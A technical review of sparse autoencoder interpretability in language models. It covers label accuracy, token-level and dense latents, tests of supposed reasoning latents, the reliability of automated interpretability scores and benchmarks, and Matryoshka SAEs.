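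In one case, the default label was about coding syntax and web development, and text written from it did not activate the latent. The trained model's label named the Dart programming language and some of its libraries, and text written from that label activated the latent at 136, above its recorded maximum of 81.

Generative accuracy mostly detects labels that are too broad, which predict firings that do not occur. To detect unexpected firings, one must instead start from the firings and check whether the label predicts them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) reports results from such a test for latents in Llama 3.2 1B that fire mainly on one language. A language model used each label to predict which new examples would activate the latent. When it predicted that a latent would fire, it was right 85% of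 the time, but it identified only 64% of the examples on which latents did fire, so more than a third of the firings in this test were unexpected.

Two of these latents fire mainly on English. One label describes conversational fragments and the other formal or factual writing, but neither mentions English. The model that wrote the labels was given only text that activated the latents, so it probably had no text in other languages for comparison. The researchers noticed the pattern because they had measured how often each latent fired in 15 languages.

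### Telling a mixed latent from a broad one

A better label can list both features in a mixed latent, but it can't separate them. The tilted latent in the two-feature example fired on the wrong feature because it contained both. Researchers can distinguish such a mixture from a single broad concept by varying the suspected features separately. Suppose the latent from the online discussion adds 5 for the Golden Gate Bridge and 1.5 for positive sentiment.

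| Text | Value if the latent mixes both features | Value if it detects praise of the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the bridge | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Mentions the bridge neutrally | 5 | 0 |
| Praises a restaurant | 1.5 | 0 |
| Describes a restaurant neutrally | 0 | 0 |

The strongest examples would look the same in both cases. The mixture is visible only in the middle two rows, which a label based on top examples would not cover.

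Han and colleagues describe a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that fires strongly on "terrestrial" and weakly on "aquatic". It fires on "aquatic" only when "terrestrial" is in the same list, so the latent doesn't seem to be a mixture of two separate features. Attention may have carried information from "terrestrial" to "aquatic".

### Latents for single tokens and short sequences

That latent detects the token "terrestrial" and fragments such as "restrial", whatever the text is about, but its Neuronpedia label was about land-based habitats, ecosystems, animals or planets. Many latents may detect specific tokens in this way. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate in *Tokenized SAEs* that 35% to 45% of the latents in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs.

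To find latents that respond to single tokens, researchers ran each token in the vocabulary through the model with only a start marker before it. At layer 8, about two thirds of the way through the model, 76% of the latents responded to at least one token. Latents that didn't respond even to common sequences of up to six tokens seemed to have more interesting meanings.

An SAE gains a lot of reconstruction accuracy from latents that fire on a particular token or short sequence. The activation at a token is usually similar to the one the model produces for that token alone, and the last three tokens generally give a good approximation. A few sequences are also far more common than the rest. If one token makes up 1% of the text and a latent for it lowers the squared error by 5 each time, the average reduction is 0.05 per token. A latent for a subtle idea that occurs once in 100,000 tokens might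 lower the error by 20 each time, but its average reduction is only 0.0002 per token. That is 250 times smaller, so training would favour the first latent.

Rarer tokens have to share latents, and Dooms and Wilhelm report that the SAE groups them with tokens of similar meaning. A latent labeled with its most common token will then also fire on the others, which the label does not predict.

They also stored a typical activation for each token in a separate table, and the SAE added the current token's entry to its reconstruction. These SAEs needed about 25% fewer active latents for the same accuracy, and fewer than 5% of their latents responded to a lone token. Apparently, the original latents had largely encoded which token was present. Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small, although the table also reduced the damage to predictions in the larger Pythia-1.4B.

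A latent that responds to a single token may still reflect something the model does. Bricken and colleagues found latents in their smallest dictionary that fired on every occurrence of a token such as " P". In larger dictionaries, these split into latents for the same token in different contexts, with different effects on the output. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for "the". Running a token through the model without context can't distinguish a context-specific latent from one that has memorised the token.

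Some latents that fire mostly on one word do not fire on it in every context. Han and colleagues tested one in Gemma 2 2B that fires on locks in programming, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. It fired on the relevant code in Python, C++ and Java, but not on a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door.

### Do reasoning latents detect reasoning?

Surface cues are a bigger problem for abstract labels. When a model works through a problem step by step, it writes words like "wait", "but" and "let" a lot. A latent that fires on "wait" would therefore distinguish reasoning from other text fairly well without representing any reasoning.

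Ma and colleagues tested whether supposed reasoning latents are of this kind. They compared 1,000 pieces of reasoning with 1,000 pieces of general web text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded the highest value of every latent on each piece. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

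The candidates were the top 100 latents, whose average $d$ in the main experiments was between 0.68 and 1.04. If the values followed a bell curve, a random piece of reasoning would score higher than a random piece of web text 68% to 77% of the time. So the typical candidate wasn't an especially good detector even before the tests began.

For each candidate, the researchers found the tokens and short sequences on which it fired most strongly, and inserted a few into web text. The simplest version used three single tokens, which they put at the start, spread through the text or substituted for other words. Other versions used two- or three-token sequences, sometimes along with the words that usually precede them. They compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and kept the result from the method with the largest effect.

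They repeated this in 22 configurations, with different models, layers, sets of reasoning text and ways of choosing candidates.

| Configurations | Candidates with a large effect ($d$ of 0.8 or more) | Candidates with any counted effect ($d$ of 0.2 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 main ones: Gemma 3 (4B and 12B) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 23–66% | 45–90% |
| 2 with Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
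| 4 with Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | 1–8% | 43–56% |
| 2 with Gemma 3 4B and other ways of choosing candidates | 59–65% | 95–96% |

The paper's figure of 45% to 90% comes from the main experiments and includes small effects. Assuming a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 means an altered text scores higher than an unaltered one only 56% of the time, compared with 71% for a $d$ of 0.8. A few tokens can trigger many candidates in the newer models, but few candidates in Gemma 2 respond strongly.

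The next test covered candidates that the inserted tokens hadn't triggered. Gemini 3 Pro was given the places where each latent fired, proposed what it might detect, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that should activate the latent, and it counted only if the activation exceeded half the latent's maximum on the reasoning samples. The other was a paraphrase of reasoning that had activated the latent, and it counted only if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

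Ma and colleagues tested 248 latents this way across the main experiments and classified none as a genuine reasoning latent. They found none in the other configurations either. One latent in Gemma 3 4B fired on instructions for assembling a bookshelf, which included the words "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece". It didn't fire on a paraphrased solution to a problem about dividing 17 candies between two children. Another fired on a first-person account of stocking an office break room, but not on a short explanation of how many stickers Jane has left after giving away four of her seven.

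### Why an L1 penalty favours the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect such latents. They model the activation in reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", always present with strength $a$. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over $k-1$ directions at right angles to the cue and to one another. The dictionary is perfect, with one latent for each of the $k$ directions.

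As in the four-feature example, the L1 penalty reduces each strength by $\lambda/2$ and removes any that are smaller than that. The cue keeps a strength of $a - \lambda/2$. The varied part has a typical strength of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each direction, so with enough directions nearly all of it falls below the cutoff. The theorem gives an upper limit on how much survives:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{2:k}\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

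Here $z_{2:k}$ is the list of values for all latents except the cue's. If $a = b = 1$, the cue and the varied content start out equally strong. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue's latent then has a value of 0.8, which keeps 64% of the cue's squared length. The exact calculation behind the theorem gives the following for the rest.

| Directions in the varied part | Typical strength in each | Share of squared length that survives |
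|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

A similar theorem applies to TopK SAEs. With 1,000 varied directions and ten active latents, the SAE can keep at most about 17% of the varied part. This differs from absorption, which occurs only when one feature is a special case of another.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that reasoning content spreads evenly and randomly over many directions. Such content has no sparse structure, so any sparse method would lose most of it. If reasoning instead consists of recurring steps, such as splitting a problem into cases or checking a result, an SAE could learn a direction for each. And if the model had one stable direction for reasoning in general, the SAE in the theorem would preserve it, as it does the cue. The theorem also lets latents have negative values and takes the dictionary as given, although a real SAE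 learns its own. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of training.

### Is the definition of a reasoning latent too strict?

To count as genuine, a latent had to fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, stay inactive on phrases that merely sound like reasoning, and keep firing when a paraphrase preserved the logic. This is a reasonable standard for claiming that a latent represents reasoning itself. A latent that fires on a break-room story but not on a solved arithmetic problem shouldn't be labeled "reasoning". The researchers also required false positives to exceed half of the latent's maximum activation, which excluded faint stray firings.

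But almost any latent might fail a determined search for exceptions. The "starts with S" latent in Gemma was useful, yet it didn't fire on "short", which would have counted as an exception. Ma and colleagues didn't run their procedure on a well-understood latent, such as one for a famous landmark, so it's hard to know how many good latents would pass.

Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. Working out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf is arguably reasoning, though not about mathematics. A better label for that latent might be "planning the next step in the first person", which is close to the one Gemini produced. The models in these tests were also processing text that others had written. A latent involved in a model's own reasoning needn't fire whenever the model processes someone else's, particularly in extracts of 64 tokens.

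The paper's small steering experiment doesn't help much. Strengthening three top candidates in Gemma 3 12B left scores on a mathematics test the same or lower. On GPQA, a set of four-choice science questions, the score fell from 38% to between 14% and 33%. Two of the three results were below the 25% expected from guessing, so the intervention probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all.

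The results are good evidence that firing more on reasoning text is not enough to justify labelling an individual latent "reasoning". They don't show that SAEs miss reasoning altogether. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a latent could respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning, or that information about reasoning could be spread over many latents.

### When the model does represent the concept

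Researchers can sometimes find a better label for an abstract latent by varying the input. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program. It fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme but not in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid function inputs, which aren't misspellings, so "errors in code" was a much better label than "typos".

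Changing the latent's value then showed that it affected the output. When the researchers raised it on a correct program, Claude produced an error message. When they forced it strongly negative on the faulty program, Claude gave the result that the program would have had without the error. This makes it hard to dismiss the firings on division by zero as accidents. (It doesn't show that the latent covers every error, and Templeton and colleagues suspect that there are many others for different kinds.)

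Sometimes the model makes a distinction that people can't see in the text. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. One token that activated it was the code for six spaces, and when the researchers decoded its other examples, they found that it fired on strings that encoded ordinary text.

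### Latents that fire on 10 to 50 percent of tokens

Researchers call a latent dense if it fires on a large share of tokens, such as a third. Any short label will leave most of a dense latent's firings unexplained, and such frequent firing seems to defeat the purpose of a sparse description. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many dense latents serve a function in the model, although many researchers have suspected that they are by-products of training.

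In one experiment, researchers removed everything along the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as usual. This means that dense latents come from something in the model's activations, and that SAE training doesn't produce them on just any data.

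Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent can't have a negative value, so an SAE needs two to represent a quantity that varies above and below a typical level. One fires when the quantity is high and the other when it is low. If such a quantity is present at every token, each latent could fire on up to about half of all tokens.

Sun and colleagues found that some latents track how far the token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which the model needs to predict things like full stops. In the early layers, others separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the" and "in". At layer 25, a fifth of the dense latents (21) raise or lower the probability of next tokens that start with a particular letter. These latents can seem to fire at random if you look only at the current word.

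Another group of latents affects how certain the model is about its next token. These latents lie mostly in directions that have little direct influence on which token the model predicts, and they are hard to interpret from the text. Removing the direction of one of them changed the uncertainty in the model's predictions far more than removing the direction of a randomly chosen latent. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers froze the step that rescales activations before the output, which suggests that the model adjusts its certainty through that step.

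Some latents seem to change meaning from one text to another. In a text about a casino, one latent of a pair fired on facts about the casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, one fired on healthcare and the other on a press conference. The researchers strengthened one latent or the other while the model continued a text, and asked a language model to judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases for the best pairs when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A fixed label can't describe such a latent, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out that it stands for something general that is hard to name.

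They explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even the useful dense latents may not match the model's own features one to one. Dense features are active together so often that an SAE can reconstruct them equally well using latents that mix them, as also happens when too many latents are allowed to fire.

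## Do interpretability scores catch these faults?

Nobody can check the firings of a million latents by hand, so researchers mostly use automated scores to judge how well labels fit. A score can detect an unexpected or missed firing only if the test includes text where one occurs, and many tests include very little such text.

### How a model scores a label

To test a label, a language model called the scorer receives it along with some new text and predicts where the latent fires. The task has three common versions:

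- In simulation, the scorer predicts the latent's value at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real values.
- In detection, it picks out the passages in which the latent fires.
- In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the latent fires on the marked tokens.

Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with people's ratings of 81 labels. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so labels that people rated as a better fit tended to score higher.

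If the scorer applies the label correctly, its mistakes are the latent's unexpected and missed firings, but accuracy lumps the two together.

The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad and leads to missed firings. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, so firings after "won't" are unexpected. (EleutherAI measures the precision and recall of the label, not of the latent, which swaps the two terms. Missed firings lower the label's precision but the latent's recall.)

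### What the test set contains

A test can show that "the word 'stop'" is too broad only if it includes passages with "stop" but no "don't" or "won't". Most tests take a random sample of the passages on which the latent is inactive. If one in 500 of those passages contains "stop" without "don't" or "won't", a sample of 50 has a 90% chance of including none. EleutherAI acknowledges that random passages are a weak test and suggests looking for near misses among passages that activate latents with similar directions.

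Absorption is even harder to detect this way. Gemma's "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short", but most passages containing "short" also contain other words starting with S. The latent therefore fires somewhere in the passage, and the scorer's prediction counts as correct.

Unexpected firings are easier to find because a test can sample directly from the passages where the latent fires, but the sample has to include weak firings. Paulo and colleagues took ten passages from each tenth of a latent's range of firings and found lower accuracy for the weakest firings, especially when the label came from the strongest examples.

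Interpretability scores are even less likely to catch these faults when all the test text is chosen at random. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would probably contain neither, so the label "Socrates" would get a perfect score despite leaving out Los Angeles.

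SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE benchmarks, mixes the two approaches. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the software collects 29 short windows for each latent, 19 where the latent fires and 10 chosen at random. It uses 15 windows to write the label and the other 14 to score it. If the 15 windows used for the label all contain firings, the test has four windows with firings and ten random ones, and a scorer that always predicted no firing would be right about 71% of the time.

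Even a balanced test is a poor measure of how often a label's predictions fail in ordinary text, because most latents rarely fire there. If a latent fires in 1% of passages, a scorer that is right on 90% of passages with firings and 90% of those without would score 0.90 on the balanced test, but only 8% of the firings it predicted in ordinary text would be right.

### How much does one latent's score mean?

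van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one part of the scoring procedure at a time, for about 250 latents per experiment. They varied the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected scores more than the design of the SAE did.

Average scores were fairly stable. In Pythia-160M, the average detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four sources of text. But the ten highest-scoring latents in one random draw generally overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. Fuzzing was the exception, but it was unreliable too, because rewording a label changed its scores a lot. A single high score for a latent may therefore be due to chance.

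Averages can also mislead because they usually count all latents equally. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. The latents with the largest shares were systematically less interpretable. Activation was also more concentrated in sparser SAEs. A list of the latents active on a text will therefore contain more poorly labelled ones than the average suggests.

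A scorer can also do well without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 latents in GPT-2 small. The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages where the latent fired and 3.6 where it didn't. A rule based only on the number of marks and the number expected in silent passages had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. When Chen removed this clue, the accuracy of one of those models changed by just 0.001, so it apparently hadn't relied on the clue. Chen doesn't conclude that published rankings are wrong, but recommends reporting each score next to the best score possible without the label.

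### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Reconstruction scores are easier to check, because researchers can build activations from features they already know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 features at random in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active per input. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20). They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

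When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three autoencoders recovered almost none, yet each explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

The second version had a more realistic spread of feature frequencies, from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

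An SAE can reconstruct so well with so few correct latents partly because a small share of features accounts for most occurrences. In the second version, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% make up almost 99%. It also helps that, with 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 will come fairly close to almost any activation, whether or not the directions are the true ones.

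Setting L0 correctly wasn't enough in this much more crowded space, although BatchTopK learned all 50 features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's model when its L0 was right. TopK did best even though it can't give extra latents to inputs with more features than average. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on active latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they didn't test this. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real activations.

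A latent can also fire incorrectly even when the autoencoder has recovered its direction. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.1. With 20 features active, these overlaps produce interference of roughly 0.5 along the direction of any absent feature, compared with a typical strength of 1 for an active feature. By this estimate, a simple encoder that used the true directions would get a reading above 1 for about 50 absent features per input. TopK could therefore have many unexpected firings even with its near-perfect dictionary. Real models have far more dimensions, so interference may be a smaller problem there.

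### SAEs with frozen random parts

For language models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training. The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must stay at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The frozen encoder keeps its random weights and learns only how high a latent's reading must be for the latent to fire, while its decoder trains normally.

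The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

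The editing test, RAVEL, copies some latent values from one word to another. For example, it might copy values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

Frozen SAEs score close to trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), though the paper's claim that they match is too strong. The 0.69 comes from SAEs with a frozen decoder and the 0.73 from SAEs with a soft-frozen decoder. Across three sets of activations, with three training runs for each SAE, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. They also had higher explained variance in all 30.

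The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction still allows a latent's decoder direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with it, which is high for a space of 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of reaching 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but a latent can capture a good deal of information about a feature at a lower similarity.

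Both kinds of frozen-decoder autoencoder have a fully trainable encoder, which determines where latents fire. Interpretability and probing scores depend on those firings, so high scores for these autoencoders don't show that random firing patterns are interpretable. The frozen-encoder autoencoder tests that more directly. Only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, on a measure where guessing would score 0.5.

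Random weights can reach even 30% because the activations aren't random. Similar texts produce similar activations, so the texts that score highest along any direction tend to have something in common. With 73,728 random directions, the closest one to a given feature would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it, over four times the typical overlap. If the feature is strong enough, that direction's latent will often fire when the feature is present. Some latents will therefore fit a label by luck, and a probe that can choose the best of 73,728 latents will find them.

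The frozen SAEs show that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's own features. An earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* made the stronger claim that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version describes its findings as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

Some tests do distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained SAE with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity on matching tasks in areas such as formal mathematics and biomedicine. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. These tasks use many latents at once, so the results don't show that any single latent fits its label.

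### SAEs trained on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the two sets of SAEs had similar fuzzing and reconstruction scores.

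One control replaced the trained model's input with fresh random numbers for each token, so that the same word had a different input every time. Fuzzing scores then fell to about chance. A random model without this change still gives each token a consistent starting vector, and an SAE can learn latents that respond to those vectors. A label such as "the word 'span'" would fit such a latent very well.

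To tell the two kinds of model apart, Heap and colleagues looked at how a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Average entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. The control with random input also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality.

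A contributor to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarised several researchers' view that the results are valid but partly due to the scoring method, and wasn't surprised that SAEs learn features of the data. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs on trained models learn nothing more than SAEs on random ones.

The scores can still be useful for finding unexpected firings despite this result. If a latent fires only on "span", its label is accurate and should get a high score, even in a random model. But the score doesn't show whether the language model learned the concept.

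### Testing the benchmarks

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of SAEBench's measures in three ways. He ran each measure five times on the same SAE to see how much the score varied. He tracked scores as SAEs trained, because scores on a good measure should generally improve during training. He also compared scores with the ground truth for 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data.

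Two of the measures test how removing latents affects probes. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for one class, such as a profession, and checks whether probes for other classes still work. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) takes a probe that relies partly on an irrelevant cue and tests whether removing the latents for that cue corrects the probe.

In the table, the smallest reliable difference is the smallest gap between two SAEs' scores, with one run each, that is unlikely to be noise. The last two columns are rank correlations with the ground truth in synthetic data.

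| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Agreement with true directions | Agreement with true firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | 0.035 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.031 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.086 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.039 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | untested | untested |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.004 | untested | untested |

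TPP and SCR did badly. With 500 latents removed, scores on both fell as training went on. With 10 removed, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR, and TPP scores had no correlation with the true directions. Chanin advises against using either.

Probing was the best of the measures that could be checked against the ground truth. The standard version uses 5 datasets and needs a difference of 0.035 for a reliable single comparison, but the trained SAE and the one with a frozen decoder differ by only 0.03. Their similar scores may therefore partly reflect noise in the test. A version with 113 datasets could reliably detect differences as small as 0.004.

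But probing agrees much better with true directions than with true firings. With 16 latents, its correlation with true firings on single-feature tasks was −0.22. Probing sets a separate threshold for each latent, so a latent that often fires weakly without its concept is penalised little or not at all. It can thus favour an SAE with a high L0 even when many of the SAE's firings are wrong.

Automated interpretability needs real text, so Chanin couldn't test it on synthetic data. Its scores were fairly consistent between runs and averaged 0.839, which is less impressive given that a scorer that always predicts no activation gets about 0.71. Consistent scores can also still be insensitive to either kind of error.

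### Which scores detect which errors?

Few interpretability scores use both a sample of the latent's activations, from weak to strong, and a sample of text that fits the label, chosen without regard to whether the latent fires on it.

| Score | Unexpected firing | Missed firing |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, added loss | No | No |
| Detection or fuzzing with firings of all strengths and random silent text | Yes | Only if common |
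| The same with only the strongest firings | Strong ones only | Only if common |
| Generative accuracy, sensitivity | No | Yes, but narrow exceptions can escape |
| Absorption rate | No | Yes, if another latent clearly takes over |
| Probing with one latent | Strong ones only | Yes, for labelled concepts |
| Probing with many latents | Little | Little, as other latents can fill the gap |
| Editing | No | No |

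*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes scoring a latent from its activations alone. This avoids penalising a latent for a bad label, but the score can't identify unexpected or missing activations without a label to compare them with.

Detection could cover both errors if the text on which the latent doesn't fire included near misses, such as "stop" without "don't", and if researchers reported the two error rates separately. Andrylie and colleagues reported the two rates separately for their language-specific latents and found that unexpected firings were the bigger problem, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

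## Can a different design avoid the trade-off?

*SynthSAEBench* is a benchmark for comparing designs on synthetic activations, built from far more known features than the 5 or 50 in the earlier models. None of the designs tested on it was best at both reconstruction and accurate firing.

### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

Each synthetic activation has 768 dimensions and is a sum of feature directions, so the linearity assumption holds by construction. With 16,384 directions in that space, the absolute cosine similarity between each feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. The most common features fire on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. An average of 34 features are active on each input, which is the true L0.

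About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only when its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time. There are also weaker random correlations among all the features.

The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because an SAE for a language model presumably has too few latents as well. Besides explained variance, the benchmark has two main measures:

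- The direction score pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages their absolute cosine similarities.
- The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the feature that its direction most resembles, and compares its firings with that feature's occurrences.

The researchers trained SAEs of five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs at each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best directions and firings but poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, had the best explained variance but poor directions and firings. BatchTopK and JumpReLU came in between.

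### How a Matryoshka SAE works

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several SAEs of increasing size that share their latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained some with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each training step works like this:

1. The latents have a fixed order, with cut-offs after the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.
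2. The encoder runs once, and BatchTopK picks the active latents as usual.
3. The decoder makes five copies of the activation, each using only the active latents before one of the cut-offs.
4. The loss adds up the squared errors of all five copies.

With $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of cut-offs and $\hat{x}_m$ for the copy made from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2,$$

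plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing. One of the first 2,048 latents contributes to all five copies, while one of the last contributes to a single copy. General concepts are useful in more copies, so training tends to put them early and leave specific ones for later.

The word "short" illustrates why this counters absorption. Its activation is $p + c$, where $p$ is "starts with S" and $c$ is "short" itself. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" comes before a cut-off and the one for "short" comes after it.

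| Latents | Active latents | Error of the full copy | Error of the smaller copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| With absorption | 1 | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary SAE produces only the full reconstruction, so absorption frees a latent without increasing the error. In a Matryoshka SAE, turning off the "starts with S" latent leaves the smaller reconstruction empty and adds 1 to its error. Absorption then lowers the total loss only if using the freed latent on another input reduces the loss there by more than 1.

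This works only when a cut-off separates the two latents. If both were among the first 2,048, every copy would include both, and absorption would still lower the training loss.

### What nesting gains and costs

At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues got these results:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

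The lower explained variance is expected because absorption and splitting let an SAE reconstruct more with the same number of active latents. At higher L0, the added loss after splicing the SAE into the model was about the same as for other designs. Training took about 50% longer.

The researchers also compared SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the latent for female words didn't fire on "Lily", because another latent fired on that name instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female names still fired on the name.

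Bussmann and colleagues also report large gains on TPP and SCR, the two measures that Chanin later advised against using. Their probing results are better evidence. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every L0 tested, though some other designs matched them at higher L0.

### Where nesting makes hedging worse

The smallest copy comes from what is effectively a small SAE, and small SAEs hedge. Suppose the smallest level has a latent for the parent $p$ but none for its child $c$, which is present on 20% of the parent's occurrences. If the latent tilts toward $c$ by an angle $\theta$, the expected error of the smallest copy when the parent is present is

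$$0.8\,\sin^2\theta + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

This is lowest at about 13 degrees, so the smallest level favours a mixed latent even when a later level has a correct latent for the child.

If two features are only correlated, the tilted latent can also fire on the wrong one. So nesting can reduce missed firings, but it may cause more unexpected ones.

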